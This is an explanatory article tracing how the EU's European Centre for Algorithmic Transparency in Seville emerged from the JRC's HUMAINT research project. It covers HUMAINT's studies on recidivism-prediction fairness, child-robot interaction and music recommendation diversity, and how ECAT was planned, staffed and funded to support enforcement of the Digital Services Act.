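# How the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency grew from the HUMAINT research project in Seville

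## What ECAT is and how HUMAINT began (2017–2018)

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) is a unit of the European Commission in Seville, Spain. It opened in April 2023 and belongs to the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service. ECAT gives the Commission technical help in enforcing the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, and works closely with DG CONNECT, the digital policy department that enforces it. Its staff inspect and test the algorithms that large platforms and search engines use to moderate content and decide what each user sees. They also advise on secure ways for regulators and outside researchers to get platforms' data. In addition, they research the long-term effects of algorithms on society, according to Knowledge4Policy's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency* (2026), the Commission's public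 page on the centre.

More than five years before ECAT opened, the JRC launched a research project at the same site called HUMAINT, short for "human behaviour and machine intelligence". Emilia Gómez, an engineer and computer scientist who had spent her career on music, led the project. *Human and machine behavior* (Gómez Gutierrez, Hupont Torres and Escobar Planas, 2023) describes its subject as the impact of algorithms "on our minds and on our decisions". HUMAINT is now a permanent JRC team, and AI Watch (2025), the Commission's observatory of AI in Europe, still listed Gómez as the team's leader in December 2025. According to her biography at CPDP, a yearly conference on privacy and data protection, the team does its work on the DSA within ECAT.

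The claim that ECAT grew out of HUMAINT needs some qualification. The Commission needed people who understood algorithms to enforce a new law, and would have needed them even if HUMAINT had never existed. ECAT is also headed by Alberto Pena Fernández, not Gómez. How much of ECAT came from HUMAINT depends on which people, questions and methods carried over, and therefore on what HUMAINT set out to do.

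The law that ECAT serves puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, which the Commission supervises itself. Each company must assess the systemic risks its service creates, such as harm to minors or elections, including risks from the service's design and algorithms. It must then act on those risks. An independent auditor examines both the assessment and the remedies, and researchers and civil society also scrutinise them. Because each company writes its own risk assessment, Commission officials can judge it only if someone working for the Commission understands the algorithm.

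Many of these algorithms are recommender systems, which select or order what a user sees, such as videos, songs or posts. One common kind compares a person's history of clicks or plays with other people's and suggests what similar users chose. Another compares the items themselves and suggests, for example, songs with a similar tempo and instruments to one the user already likes. An employee doesn't pick the individual items in either case. The order also differs between users, so an inspector learns little from looking at a single screen.

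### A temporary project at the Joint Research Centre

*Artificial Intelligence at the JRC* (Anderberg, Asturiol and colleagues, 2019) describes the JRC's mission as supplying EU policymakers with independent evidence. Its scientists advise, but their findings do not bind the Commission or represent its position. They work at several sites, including Ispra in northern Italy and Seville. Much of their work, such as monitoring farmland by satellite or screening shipping containers for customs fraud, supports a particular policy.

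HUMAINT started in a different part of the JRC, the Centre for Advanced Studies, which was created in 2016 for emerging subjects that might otherwise fall outside the JRC's support for policy. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Centre for Advanced Studies*, a brochure on the centre's first projects, a senior scientist with an established reputation, often from outside the JRC, leads each project. Projects, including HUMAINT, may last three years at most, after which the JRC may take the work into its core research. A sister project on population and migration became part of the JRC's regular work programme in 2019.

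HUMAINT began as half of a larger proposal. According to a history of Digitranscope, the other half (Joint Research Centre, 2021), the JRC had planned an exploratory project on digital transformation that would cover two questions: how a glut of information "reverses the cognitive balance between humans and machines", and how digital technology affects the rules and institutions of modern societies. In 2017 the proposal became two projects, with HUMAINT taking the first question and Digitranscope the second.

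That division complicates the account of ECAT as a direct descendant of HUMAINT, because HUMAINT's subject was, at least on paper, further from regulation than Digitranscope's. But Digitranscope's researchers went on to examine how governments, companies and citizens might share data, and tested digital replicas of cities as an aid to policy, so that project did not become a study of platform supervision either.

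### Why a music researcher

Universitat Pompeu Fabra, Gómez's university, announced the project in autumn 2017. According to the university's *Emilia Gómez will lead the JRC project HUMAINT* (2017), it would run for three years in Seville and study the potential impact of machine learning on "human behaviour and societal welfare". A call for postdoctoral researchers was open, but the project had no team yet. On 9 November the university held a lunchtime debate at which Gómez introduced the project. Carlos Castillo, a colleague who worked on social computing, spoke about algorithmic bias. Xavier Serra drew on his music research project to discuss cultural bias in computational models, and Vladimir Estivill spoke about ethical decisions by robots.

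The post brought Gómez back to Seville, where she had taken a degree in telecommunication engineering and studied piano at the conservatoire. She had then gone to IRCAM, the music research institute in Paris, and to Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, where she finished a doctorate in computer science in 2006. She joined the university's Music Technology Group and became an associate professor in 2011. In 2017 she became the first woman president of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval. She started at the JRC in January 2018 while on leave from the university. That September, Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *Interview to Emilia Gómez* (2018) still listed her as a tenured member of staff and deputy director of her department.

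Music information retrieval is the study of how computers can analyse, search and sort music. Gómez told Tara Chklovski (in *Emilia Gómez*) that her group first tried to understand how people describe music, such as which instruments are playing or whether a song is sad or happy. The group then built algorithms that produce these descriptions automatically, so that people can search a huge collection for a fast song or a song with a guitar. In PHENICX, a European project, she and her partners built an app with information about Beethoven's *Eroica* symphony for use before, during and after a performance. She told the European Science-Media Hub (*A scientist's opinion*, 2022) that the aim was to help people who did not know classical music well.

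The 2017 announcement gave no reasons for choosing Gómez, but her remarks from the time suggest some. Speaking to Cynthia Liem and Jochen Huber for the newsletter of a society of multimedia researchers, she described a field that already mixed computer science with psychology, neuroscience, music theory and library science. HUMAINT needed the same kind of mixture. She admitted that working across disciplines had a drawback, since engineers saw her as a musician and musicians saw her as an engineer.

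In the same interview, she said she hoped music algorithms would lead listeners to the "long tail", the large body of music that few people hear, and through it to new ideas and other cultures. This hope assumes that a recommender system can change a person's taste. If it can widen taste, it can presumably narrow it too, which raises the question of what such systems do to opinions. This is an inference from what she said, not a documented reason for her appointment, but it agrees with the OECD's later biography, *Emilia Gomez Gutiérrez*, in which her research on the social, cultural and ethical impact of AI starts "from music".

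### The Barcelona workshop of March 2018

HUMAINT held its kick-off workshop at Universitat Pompeu Fabra on 5 and 6 March 2018. Many participants came from Gómez's own department, and the university's *HUMAINT, project led by Emilia Gómez at the JRC* lists them. Castillo and Serra attended again. Gustavo Deco and Rubén Moreno worked on computational neuroscience, Anders Jonsson on artificial intelligence, Sergi Jordà on human-computer interaction, and Miguel Ángel González Ballester on medical technology. Three former members of the department came from industry: Joan Serrà from the telephone company Telefónica, Fabien Girardin from the bank BBVA's data business, and Fabien Gouyon from Pandora, a music streaming service that depends on recommendation.

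The organisers wanted a research roadmap, a community of researchers to work with, and concrete collaborations between the JRC and outsiders. The roadmap was the substantial part. It was to review the literature, name the open problems and reach agreement on practical ways to tackle them, under three heads:

- how human intelligence compares with machine intelligence;
- what algorithms might do to people's cognitive capabilities and decisions;
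- what needs there were for evaluation and regulation.

The results came out later in 2018 in *Assessing the impact of machine intelligence on human behaviour* (Gómez, Castillo and colleagues, 2018). The report collected short position statements from the experts, including the challenges each saw ahead, and closed with a list of emerging research topics and strategies. Its 26 authors included Vicky Charisi, Songül Tolan and Marius Miron, who are also named alongside Gómez on *HUMAINT* (Gomez Gutierrez, Charisi and colleagues, 2021), a brochure about the project.

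In HUMAINT's view, machine intelligence could help people think, but algorithms could also sway personal decisions and raise privacy problems. This summary comes from *European Commission initiatives to explore regulatory requirements for AI* (2018), which UnBias, a British research project on algorithmic bias, wrote after taking part in the workshop. On this view, a person makes a decision and the algorithm influences it from outside.

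*AI Extenders* (2019), by Hernández-Orallo and Vold, who had both co-written the report, took a more radical line. It starts from the extended mind thesis in philosophy, which holds that a tool can be part of a person's thinking if it does work the brain would otherwise do. The usual example is a notebook that stands in for a failing memory. The paper argues that much AI has no goals of its own and is used as a cognitive tool in this way, but that it can extend the mind towards "totally new capabilities", which brings ethical and technical problems that a notebook does not. If this is right, it is hard to say where the algorithm's influence stops and the person's own judgement begins. The DSA takes the less radical view that an algorithm is part of a company's service, and deals with the harm that service may do to its users.

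Philosophers, lawyers, neuroscientists, psychologists and computer scientists had taken part, and Gómez came away from the two days convinced that the subject needed all of them. She told Liem and Huber that language was the hard part, and suggested that such mixed teams might have to write their own glossaries.

Of the roadmap's three headings, evaluation and regulation is the most closely related to the work of ECAT, whose staff now test algorithms on behalf of a regulator. The connection is limited, because the heading covered algorithms in general and the Commission did not propose the DSA until December 2020. According to UnBias's summary, HUMAINT's task was to "identify challenges that policy makers need to address in the future", which meant advising on rules that had not yet been written. Inspecting a named company under an existing law is different work and requires legal powers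 that no research project has.

EU politicians and officials were also discussing AI more broadly that week. On 7 March the Greens in the European Parliament held a hearing on AI and ethics, where an official from DG CONNECT spoke. Two days later the Commission's advisory group on ethics called for a common ethical and legal framework for AI and robots, and the Commission invited applications for a high-level expert group on AI. The Commission wanted a European approach to AI ready by mid-year.

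HUMAINT was a small, new project within the JRC. On 23 May 2018 the JRC held its first internal workshop on AI, in Ispra, and more than 100 staff answered a survey about their work on AI. Gómez presented HUMAINT in the session on new initiatives, according to the agenda in Anderberg and colleagues. The session on support for policy, earlier that morning, included a study by Álvaro Gómez Losada of algorithmic pricing on Amazon's marketplace in Italy and Spain. So at least one JRC researcher presenting separately from HUMAINT was studying a large platform's algorithms in 2018, and ECAT's line of work had more than one forerunner at the JRC. The participants concluded that the JRC needed a research agenda on AI that included transparency and accountability. They also worried about losing the results of temporary staff who left, a risk that was higher for a three-year project than for most.

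At the end of the year, the JRC report *Artificial Intelligence* (Annoni, Benczur and colleagues, 2018), co-written by Gómez, acknowledged that "we still know very little" about how AI would change the way people think, make decisions and relate to each other.

By 2020, HUMAINT's plans included recommender systems, though not as the first item. *Assessing the impact of AI on human behaviour* (Gómez, 2022), a set of slides from a 2020 winter school, lists five questions for policymakers. The first is how AI affects human decisions, with the prediction of reoffending as the example, and the next three concern social robots and children, jobs, and medicine. The fifth is how recommender systems would affect opinion and culture, which is close to what the DSA now requires very large platforms to examine. The slides then list the team's five research topics for pursuing these questions, the fifth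 of which is music.

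## What HUMAINT studied before ECAT (2018–2022)

When the Commission planned ECAT in 2022, HUMAINT had already run experiments on several of the topics in Gómez's slides. These experiments are the best evidence of what the team could offer a regulator. Its researchers had tested prediction software for unequal treatment and watched children solve puzzles with a robot. They were also sending volunteers electronic music every weekday for a month to see whether their attitudes changed. None of these studies examined a large platform's own algorithm.

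### Predicting which young people will reoffend

Justice systems in many countries use risk assessments to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. For some assessments, a professional works through a checklist, while for others an algorithm learns from past cases. In *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness*, Tolan, Miron and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches on records from Catalonia's juvenile justice system. They asked which predicted reoffending better, and whether either treated men and women, or Spaniards and foreigners, differently.

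Songül Tolan and Marius Miron worked at the JRC, Gómez at both the JRC and Universitat Pompeu Fabra, and Carlos Castillo only at Pompeu Fabra. Biotech Spain's *Can algorithms effectively predict if a young person will reoffend* reports that the research was done under an agreement between Pompeu Fabra and the University of Barcelona, so only part of it can be credited to HUMAINT.

The checklist was SAVRY, the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth. A professional rates 24 risk factors as low, moderate or high, and notes whether each of six protective factors is present. For "history of violence", for example, no earlier violent acts counts as low, one or two as moderate, and three or more as high. The professional then gives an overall judgement, which doesn't have to follow the total.

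The data covered 4,753 people who had finished a sentence in 2010 for crimes committed at ages 12 to 17. The researchers checked whether each had reoffended by the end of 2015. Only 855 had a SAVRY assessment, so the comparison used only them. The team trained seven kinds of machine learning model on the SAVRY answers, on basic facts such as sex, nationality and number of earlier crimes, or on both. They tested each model only on people left out of its training data.

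The team measured accuracy by the "area under the curve", which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of people by risk. The SAVRY total scored 0.64 and the professionals' overall judgement 0.66. The best model scored 0.66 with the SAVRY answers alone, 0.70 with the basic facts, and 0.71 with both. Machine learning was therefore slightly more accurate, and most of the gain came from the basic facts.

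Those facts also made the results less equal. The main measure here is the false positive rate:

**False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)**

FP (false positives) is the number of people whom the model labels high risk but who do not reoffend. TN (true negatives) is the number whom it correctly labels low risk. The rate is therefore the share of non-reoffenders whom the model wrongly labels high risk. Among people who did not reoffend, the models were almost twice as likely to label a foreigner high risk as a Spaniard. The SAVRY total gave much more even results, although it also disadvantaged young people of Maghrebi (North African) origin compared with Spaniards.

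Part of the explanation is that the groups reoffend at different rates. In the data, 46% of foreigners reoffended, against 32% of Spaniards, and 40% of men, against 20% of women. Nationality and sex therefore help predict reoffending, and the models relied on them heavily. But a model that raises foreigners' risk scores in general also raises them for the 54% who do not reoffend. SAVRY's 24 factors contain little of this information. On average, foreigners scored only about one point higher than Spaniards, out of a possible 48.

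### Why fairness measures conflict

A few months before the Catalan study came out, the HUMAINT working paper *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (Tolan, 2018) reviewed computer scientists' definitions of fairness, of which there were at least 21. Under "demographic parity", an algorithm labels the same share of each group high risk, whatever those people go on to do. Under "error rate balance", it makes each kind of mistake equally often in each group. Under "calibration", a risk score means the same thing for everyone, so if 60% of Spaniards with a certain score reoffend, 60% of foreigners with that score do too.

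Error rate balance and calibration came into conflict over COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment that American courts use. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who had not reoffended, COMPAS had rated 42% of black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 22% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its scores were calibrated, since black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at nearly the same rate. Both claims could be true. As Tolan explains, later research proved that, unless a score predicts perfectly, it cannot meet both standards when the groups' base rates differ.

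The Catalan base rates show why. A hypothetical model assesses 100 foreigners and 100 Spaniards. It identifies half the reoffenders in each group, and half of its high-risk labels are correct in each group, which is a simple form of calibration.

| | Foreigners | Spaniards |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 46 | 32 |
| Do not reoffend | 54 | 68 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 23 | 16 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 23 | 16 |
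| False positive rate | 23/54 = 43% | 16/68 = 24% |

A high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups, but foreigners who don't reoffend are 1.8 times as likely to get one as people in the other group who don't reoffend. This is close to the gap in the Catalan study, although the real models also had other sources of inequality. Lowering the foreigners' rate to 24% would mean either labelling fewer foreign reoffenders high-risk or making the label more reliable for one group than for the other.

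Hiding nationality from the model doesn't solve the problem, because other information can stand in for it. The models that used only SAVRY answers had no data on nationality, but still produced unequal errors for young Maghrebis. Tolan and colleagues proposed no remedy. They considered setting a different cut-off for each group, but warned that this could leave dangerous people unsupervised or place harmless people under supervision.

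In the working paper, Tolan proposed choosing a fairness measure case by case, with attention to who is harmed by each error. Tolan also called for enough transparency to allow regular fairness audits, and noted that someone would have to decide who should carry them out and who should pay for them. The DSA later settled part of this for very large platforms by requiring independent audits. Tolan mentioned that fairness also matters in recommender systems and targeted advertising, but the paper covered only algorithms that sort people into categories.

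### How far the Catalan result holds

According to Miron's blog post *Machine Learning may lead to unfairness*, the Catalan study won the best paper award at the International Conference on AI and Law. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) soon cited the study alongside COMPAS as a real-world example.

Its main weakness is the sample. The 855 people with a SAVRY assessment had a higher risk of violence than the rest, and some national groups, such as the 37 non-Spanish Europeans, were too small to analyse. The study also counted rearrests rather than crimes. If the police watch one group more closely, its base rate will look higher than it is, and a model will learn the error. The error bars come from repeating the analysis 50 times on the same people with different random splits, so they don't show how the results would change with another year's group.

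*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023), published four years later, was the nearest thing to a reply. It used 4,652 people from the same Catalan data and held back a fifth of them for testing. Even so, the uncertainty for small groups was so high that reliable statements about a model's fairness were "near-impossible". The paper tested its own models, so it did not overturn the earlier finding, but its result is a good reason not to put much weight on the exact size of the gaps.

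The study gave HUMAINT practice in choosing a measure of an algorithm's harm and finding out who bears it, a task that later mattered to ECAT. The conditions were much easier than in platform supervision because the team had the complete data, built the models itself and could publish its code.

### Children and a tabletop robot

HUMAINT studied how a machine's behaviour affects children while they are still learning. In 2019, Charisi, Gomez and colleagues ran the first experiment, which tested whether children learn more if they decide when a robot should help (*Child-Robot Collaborative Problem-Solving and the Importance of Child's Voluntary Interaction*, 2020).

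Twenty children aged 6 to 11 took part at a summer camp in a Spanish primary school. Their task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *d* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*d* − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and seven disks need 127. The best move sometimes seems to lead away from the goal, and a child has to learn to resist the more obvious one.

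The robot was Haru, a small tabletop machine with screens for eyes. It could suggest the best next move by showing the colour of a disk and the number of a peg. It did this at every turn for ten of the children. The other ten worked alone but could ask for help by speaking or pressing a button. Each child had four sessions over a week, with the robot taking part in only the second and third. The children knew that a hidden researcher was operating Haru.

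Charisi and colleagues measured each child's extra moves as a proportion of the shortest solution. While the robot was helping, the children who took turns with it stayed closer to the shortest solution. In the final session, without the robot, the children who had asked for help only when they wanted it did better, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). Across both groups, the improvement from the first session to the last was not statistically significant (p = 0.286), so the experiment did not establish that the children had learned to solve the puzzle better.

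There are also reasons to doubt the difference between the groups. Six of the ten children in the help-on-demand group did not complete the first session, which makes it hard to know whether the groups started at the same level. The children also chose how many disks to attempt. On the five-disk puzzle the help-on-demand group did far better in the final session, but on the six-disk puzzle it did worse, and each comparison involves only a handful of attempts. Because every child worked with the robot, the study cannot show whether having one was better than having none.

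The researchers wanted a larger sample and a robot that could act without an operator. A 2024 slide deck by Vinagre, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, *Recommender systems research under the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act*, lists further work with 84 children in 2020–2021 on how a robot affects group behaviour and on children's perception and trust. *The effects of robot cognitive reliability and social positioning on child-robot team dynamics* (2021) describes the work on groups, in which an autonomous version of Haru solved problems with pairs of children aged 5 to 8. The researchers wanted to see how the robot's behaviour changed the relationship between the two children, since both learn more when both take an active part.

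"Cognitive reliability" in the title refers to how dependably the robot does the task, which is also relevant to trust. Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, a separate American team, found in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* that school-age children do not simply believe whatever a machine tells them. That result comes from different children and robots, so it can't replace HUMAINT's own.

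This research relates to platform supervision mostly through its methods and subject. Very large platforms must assess the risk of harm to minors, and HUMAINT had experience of recruiting children, getting consent from them and their parents, and analysing video of their behaviour. But solving a puzzle with a tabletop robot is very different from watching a feed of videos on a phone, and the 2019 results don't carry over.

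### Does a recommender system change what people like?

The music study, which grew out of interviews with listeners, came closest to ECAT's later work. After the interviews, Porcaro (2022) proposed in *Diversity in the Music Listening Experience* to send people varied recommendations over a long period and follow what happened. Most research on the long-term effects of recommender systems instead uses simulated users, whose behaviour depends on the researchers' assumptions.

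The experiment ran for 12 weeks, from May to July 2022. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, recruited 110 people from Portugal, Italy and Spain who were not devoted listeners to electronic music. For the first four weeks, the researchers only recorded the participants' normal listening. For the next four, the participants heard a three-minute mix of electronic music every weekday, 20 in all. They received no mixes in the last four weeks. Half the group heard a different genre in each session, while the other half heard only trance, a fast and energetic style.

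Lorenzo Porcaro, like Gómez, was affiliated with both the JRC and Universitat Pompeu Fabra. The university's ethics committee approved the study, so this was again joint work. Gómez's 2020 slides still listed Porcaro only under the university, which suggests that the collaboration brought him into the JRC.

The researchers measured attitudes in several ways. They asked whether people would be open to listening to an hour of electronic music a month, a week or a day. They used a timed word-sorting test to detect positive or negative associations that people might not report. After each mix, participants could open a playlist of the full tracks, for no extra pay.

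Variety made people more curious. In a typical session, 15 people in the varied group opened the playlist, compared with 9 in the trance group, even though the varied group tended to like the music less. Variety also changed some beliefs. At the start, 79% of the varied group disagreed that electronic music mostly uses acoustic instruments, and afterwards only about half disagreed. The trance group's answers to this question hardly changed.

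The evidence that varied recommendations change broader attitudes is weaker than the evidence that they make people explore more while receiving them. Openness to electronic music rose slightly across both groups during the month of recommendations, but the rise was no longer statistically significant four weeks later. At that point, the varied and trance groups did not differ significantly in openness or in the word-sorting test. These two measures do not support the suggestion in the paper's summary that diversity "may be responsible for long-term impacts on listeners' attitudes".

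There is even less evidence on habits. Because of technical problems, only 66 participants had usable listening records, and Porcaro and colleagues used these to describe what participants listened to rather than to test whether it had changed. Sixteen of the 110 participants dropped out of the analysis. Every participant also received electronic music, so the study can compare varied recommendations with narrow ones, but it cannot separate the effect of either from the effect of taking part and answering the same questionnaire six times.

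The set-up also showed the limits of working from outside a platform. The team made its own recommendations and had no access to the system that chose songs for participants on Spotify. It put the playlists on YouTube because Spotify's algorithm might have responded to the new listening by recommending more electronic music, which would have spoiled the records. It also relied on Spotify's descriptions of songs without knowing exactly how the company produced them, whereas an inspector with legal powers can ask the company.

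### Policy work and the seven requirements

Alongside its experiments, HUMAINT worked with AI Watch on uses of AI with a strong social impact, including criminal justice, medicine, children and robots, self-driving vehicles, and music. AI Watch used these cases to develop ways to check AI systems for bias, make them more transparent, and keep people in control of them.

For HUMAINT's research on jobs, according to Gómez, the team linked work tasks to 14 cognitive abilities, such as planning or visual processing, and then linked those to the abilities that AI researchers were trying to reproduce. The team concluded early on that machine learning had advanced mainly in perception. In another HUMAINT project, divinAI, the JRC and Universitat Pompeu Fabra measured the diversity of AI conferences by gender, geography and type of employer, using formulas that biologists use to measure species diversity.

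The shared framework for much of the policy work was a list of seven requirements for trustworthy AI, published in 2019. An expert group that the Commission had appointed wrote the list, not HUMAINT. The requirements, with examples from Vinagre and colleagues, are:

- human agency and oversight, so that people keep their autonomy and can supervise the system;
- technical robustness and safety, including accuracy and resistance to attack;
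- privacy and data governance;
- transparency, including explanations of how a system reaches its results;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- societal and environmental well-being, including effects on democracy;
- accountability, including audits and redress for people whom a system harms.

HUMAINT's studies fit several of these requirements. The Catalan study tested for discrimination, and the robot experiment varied how much control a child had. But the requirements were voluntary guidelines that the Commission encouraged companies to follow. The Commission then based its proposed AI Act on some of them. The Act bans some uses of AI and sets conditions for others classified as high-risk.

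Facial processing was one of the most disputed subjects in the AI Act. It covers software that identifies people from their faces or estimates things like their age or emotions. AI Watch lists facial analysis among the topics of its work with HUMAINT. The final Act bans facial recognition systems trained on indiscriminately collected images, and emotion recognition at work or in education except for health or safety reasons. It also restricts identifying people at a distance in real time. HUMAINT's research gave the Commission in-house expertise on a subject it was about to regulate, but this does not prove that the team's findings changed any of these rules.

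## How the Commission set up ECAT in Seville (2022–2023)

The European Parliament approved the DSA on 5 July 2022. The same day, Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, published *Sneak peek*, a blog post on how the Commission would enforce the law. He announced that DG CONNECT and the JRC would establish a "high-profile" centre for algorithmic transparency, whose scientists would assist DG CONNECT's enforcement teams. He planned to expand those teams to more than 100 full-time staff, who would also work on the Digital Markets Act, a companion law on competition. Very large platforms would pay a fee towards the cost of supervising them.

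Breton wrote that the Commission was "not starting from a blank sheet", citing DG CONNECT's experience in policy work and in enforcing telecoms rules. He did not mention Seville or the JRC's research on AI. According to Breton, the Commission needed ECAT because its new tasks required more skills in data science and algorithms than it had.

### The task force's plan

A joint task force of the JRC and DG CONNECT worked on the design. On 12 July it presented its plan to the e-Commerce Expert Group, a group of national experts, and two days later the task force's slides went to the member states' delegations in the Council. The slides name four regulatory problems, as headings only. In plain terms, they are:

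- socio-technical complexity, meaning that an algorithm's effects depend on the people who use it as well as on the software;
- information asymmetries, since a company knows far more about its algorithm than users or officials do;
- lack of agency and unilateral design choices, since the company decides how the service works and users have little say;
- the need for "adapted capability for regulatory supervision", or regulators with the right skills and tools.

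HUMAINT had been studying the first problem since 2018, while the last one concerned the Commission itself as the new supervisor.

According to the slides, the DSA responds by giving users more power, imposing duties on platforms, and providing for scrutiny by the public and regulators. ECAT would serve the regulators, and the task force gave it three roles. The first was technical support. ECAT's staff would test algorithms, analyse the platforms' risk assessments and audits, help with inspections, and develop methods for giving researchers access to data. The second was research on systemic risks, ways to make algorithms transparent and accountable, and the algorithms' long-term effects. The third was to build a network of national authorities, researchers, companies, civil society groups and independent auditors so they could share findings and methods.

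The research role looks a lot like HUMAINT's existing programme. The task force wanted behavioural scientists, psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists to work together, much as Gómez had wanted after the Barcelona workshop, so someone familiar with HUMAINT's work may have helped write the plan. But the slides name no authors and mention neither HUMAINT nor Seville, and anyone planning research on how platforms affect people might have chosen the same disciplines. The support role had no real counterpart in HUMAINT, which had never inspected a company.

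The task force planned to open recruitment in September and to set up the centre when the DSA entered into force, which it expected in October or November 2022. The centre would start operating in February 2023, when the task force expected very large platforms' duties to begin.

### Five inspectors and one researcher

Some of ECAT's first vacancies were for seconded national experts, who work at the Commission while their employers at home keep paying their salaries.

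In one job notice, the European Commission sought five people to work on inspections. They would join case teams, deal with the platforms' technical departments and design experiments to measure an algorithm's risks. Useful experience included reading source code, collecting data from websites on a large scale and carrying out on-site inspections. Applicants needed either a doctorate or two years of research experience, but the notice described them as problem-solvers who would link pieces of evidence under strict rules for handling cases.

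The other notice (European Commission, 2022) was for a single research post. This job was much closer to HUMAINT's work. It covered methods for ensuring fairness, transparency and human oversight, and analysis of how algorithms affect society and fundamental rights. The Commission preferred candidates who had published on these subjects and had assessed recommender systems by studying either the systems or their users. HUMAINT had taken the second approach in its music experiment.

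Five of the six posts in these two notices were for a kind of work that HUMAINT did not do, and the researcher hired for the sixth would also support enforcement. The notices are only a small sample of ECAT's hiring. According to both, the posts were in JRC.B.6, a unit under Carlos Torrecilla Salinas, and the jobholders would contribute to the JRC's wider research on trustworthy AI.

### The first ten researchers

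The Commission formally announced the new centre on 22 November 2022, six days after the DSA entered into force. It was already advertising for specialists in data science, algorithm design and auditing, with applications due by 9 January 2023. It was also recruiting lawyers for the DSA team in DG CONNECT, according to the Law Society Gazette's *European Commission to set up algorithmic transparency unit* (2022).

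*Seville Opens European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency Headquarters*, a notice from Spain's investment agency, Invest in Spain, put the number of recruits at around twenty. Ten researchers who worked on AI Watch in Seville would join first, in January. Laurens Boven reported matching figures in Innovation Origins the week the DSA entered into force, with a planned team of 30, of whom the Commission had already hired ten. If these were the same ten, a third of the planned staff came from existing research in Seville, and open recruitment was to supply the rest. Pena (2025) later counted 37 staff, more than originally planned.

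The ten researchers are the most concrete link between ECAT and the earlier work in Seville, but they came from AI Watch, and Invest in Spain did not name them or mention HUMAINT. HUMAINT supplied AI Watch with studies, so the two groups certainly overlapped, but they were not the same. In early 2023, the JRC advertised for a researcher to coordinate the AI Watch Index, a set of indicators on AI. The European Commission's *Call for applications* placed that post in the JRC's Digital Economy Unit. Part of AI Watch therefore stayed outside ECAT, and a researcher could work on AI Watch without belonging to HUMAINT.

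*European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT)* (Gomez Gutierrez, Soler Garrido and colleagues, 2024) presented the new centre to the public. It has ten authors, with Gómez first. They include Lorenzo Porcaro, who had run the music experiment, and Marina Escobar Planas and Isabelle Hupont Torres, who had written a description of HUMAINT with Gómez in 2023. These ten may not be the ten researchers of 2022, because ECAT had been recruiting for more than a year when the publication appeared in February 2024, and the only link between the two groups is their size. Some of the first ten researchers probably came from HUMAINT, but there is no good evidence that all of them did.

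### Why Seville

The JRC already had buildings and staff in Seville, so the Commission did not have to find a new site. Invest in Spain reported that most of the team and its management would work in Seville, with smaller groups in Ispra and Brussels.

In November 2022, Mangin wrote in *European Commission announces creation of European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency for DSA*, for the news service Agence Europe, that the centre would be in Brussels, not Seville. This was probably a mistake rather than a change of plan, since Boven had named Seville the week before and Brussels was one of the three sites. By the following April, Agence Europe's *European Commission to inaugurate European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency on Tuesday* (2023) also gave the location as Seville.

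Two officials gave reasons for choosing Seville. According to Invest in Spain, Mikel Landabaso, the JRC director to whom ECAT first reported, attributed DG CONNECT's choice to the work of the Digital Economy Unit, which Torrecilla led. Landabaso was close to the decision, but he had a reason to praise the unit, which seems to have been part of his directorate. His explanation supports a link with research in Seville, but he credited a unit that studied the digital economy in general. Torrecilla was also the head of unit on ECAT's first vacancy notices, so on paper ECAT began inside an existing JRC unit and became a separate one later.

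Alberto Pena Fernández, who became ECAT's head in May 2023, answered the same question in an interview published by Periódico Avenida. He said that people in Seville had been analysing AI for quite some time, and that the city had a base of knowledge and scientists who had developed many things. He also said the Commission saw an opportunity to work with local authorities, who wanted to build a technology hub in the area. His first reason fits HUMAINT well, although he did not name the project, but the second is unrelated to research. Pena had only just arrived in the city and was explaining a decision that others had made before he came.

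### Who paid

ECAT's early funding also came through DSA enforcement. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) put the total cost of enforcing the law at €26.87 million from 16 November 2022 to the end of 2023. More than half, €15.03 million, went to agreements within the Commission. These included two between DG CONNECT and the JRC for risk assessment and algorithmic expertise, which the Commission described as essential to its supervision. The report does not name ECAT or give the cost of each agreement, so €15.03 million is an upper limit for the two JRC agreements, not ECAT's budget.

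The fee on platforms that Breton had announced did not fund the centre at first. The Commission estimated that it would need €45.24 million from the fee in 2024, including the cost of 123 full-time posts. According to the Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation of the amount of external assigned revenues* (2023), this sum excluded ECAT because other sources were provisionally funding it until 2025. The main source was the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology.

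In the same document, the Commission budgeted for staff to manage "activities carried out by or with" ECAT under Article 64 of the DSA, which concerns the development of expertise for supervising platforms. The Commission thus treated DG CONNECT as, in effect, a client that paid for expertise and directed some of its use, whereas HUMAINT had started without such a client.

DG CONNECT's DSA enforcement team was also growing quickly, from 29 people in March 2023 to 69 in December. When the 30-person centre opened, it was about as big as the whole team it was meant to help.

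### The opening and a head from outside

The JRC inaugurated ECAT on 18 April 2023 at Las Setas, a landmark in the centre of Seville. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Presentation European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency*, the event ran for two and a half hours and included live demonstrations of what the centre might do. IEU Monitoring's list of speakers included the heads of the JRC and DG CONNECT, the mayor of Seville, and Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's team for ethics and transparency in algorithms.

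For the opening, the European Commission's *DSA enforcement* (2023) described a team of data scientists, AI experts, social scientists and legal experts who would check whether platforms' algorithms met the law's requirements. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, said they would "look under the hood" of the largest platforms for the first time. The statement then described research as essential to this mission.

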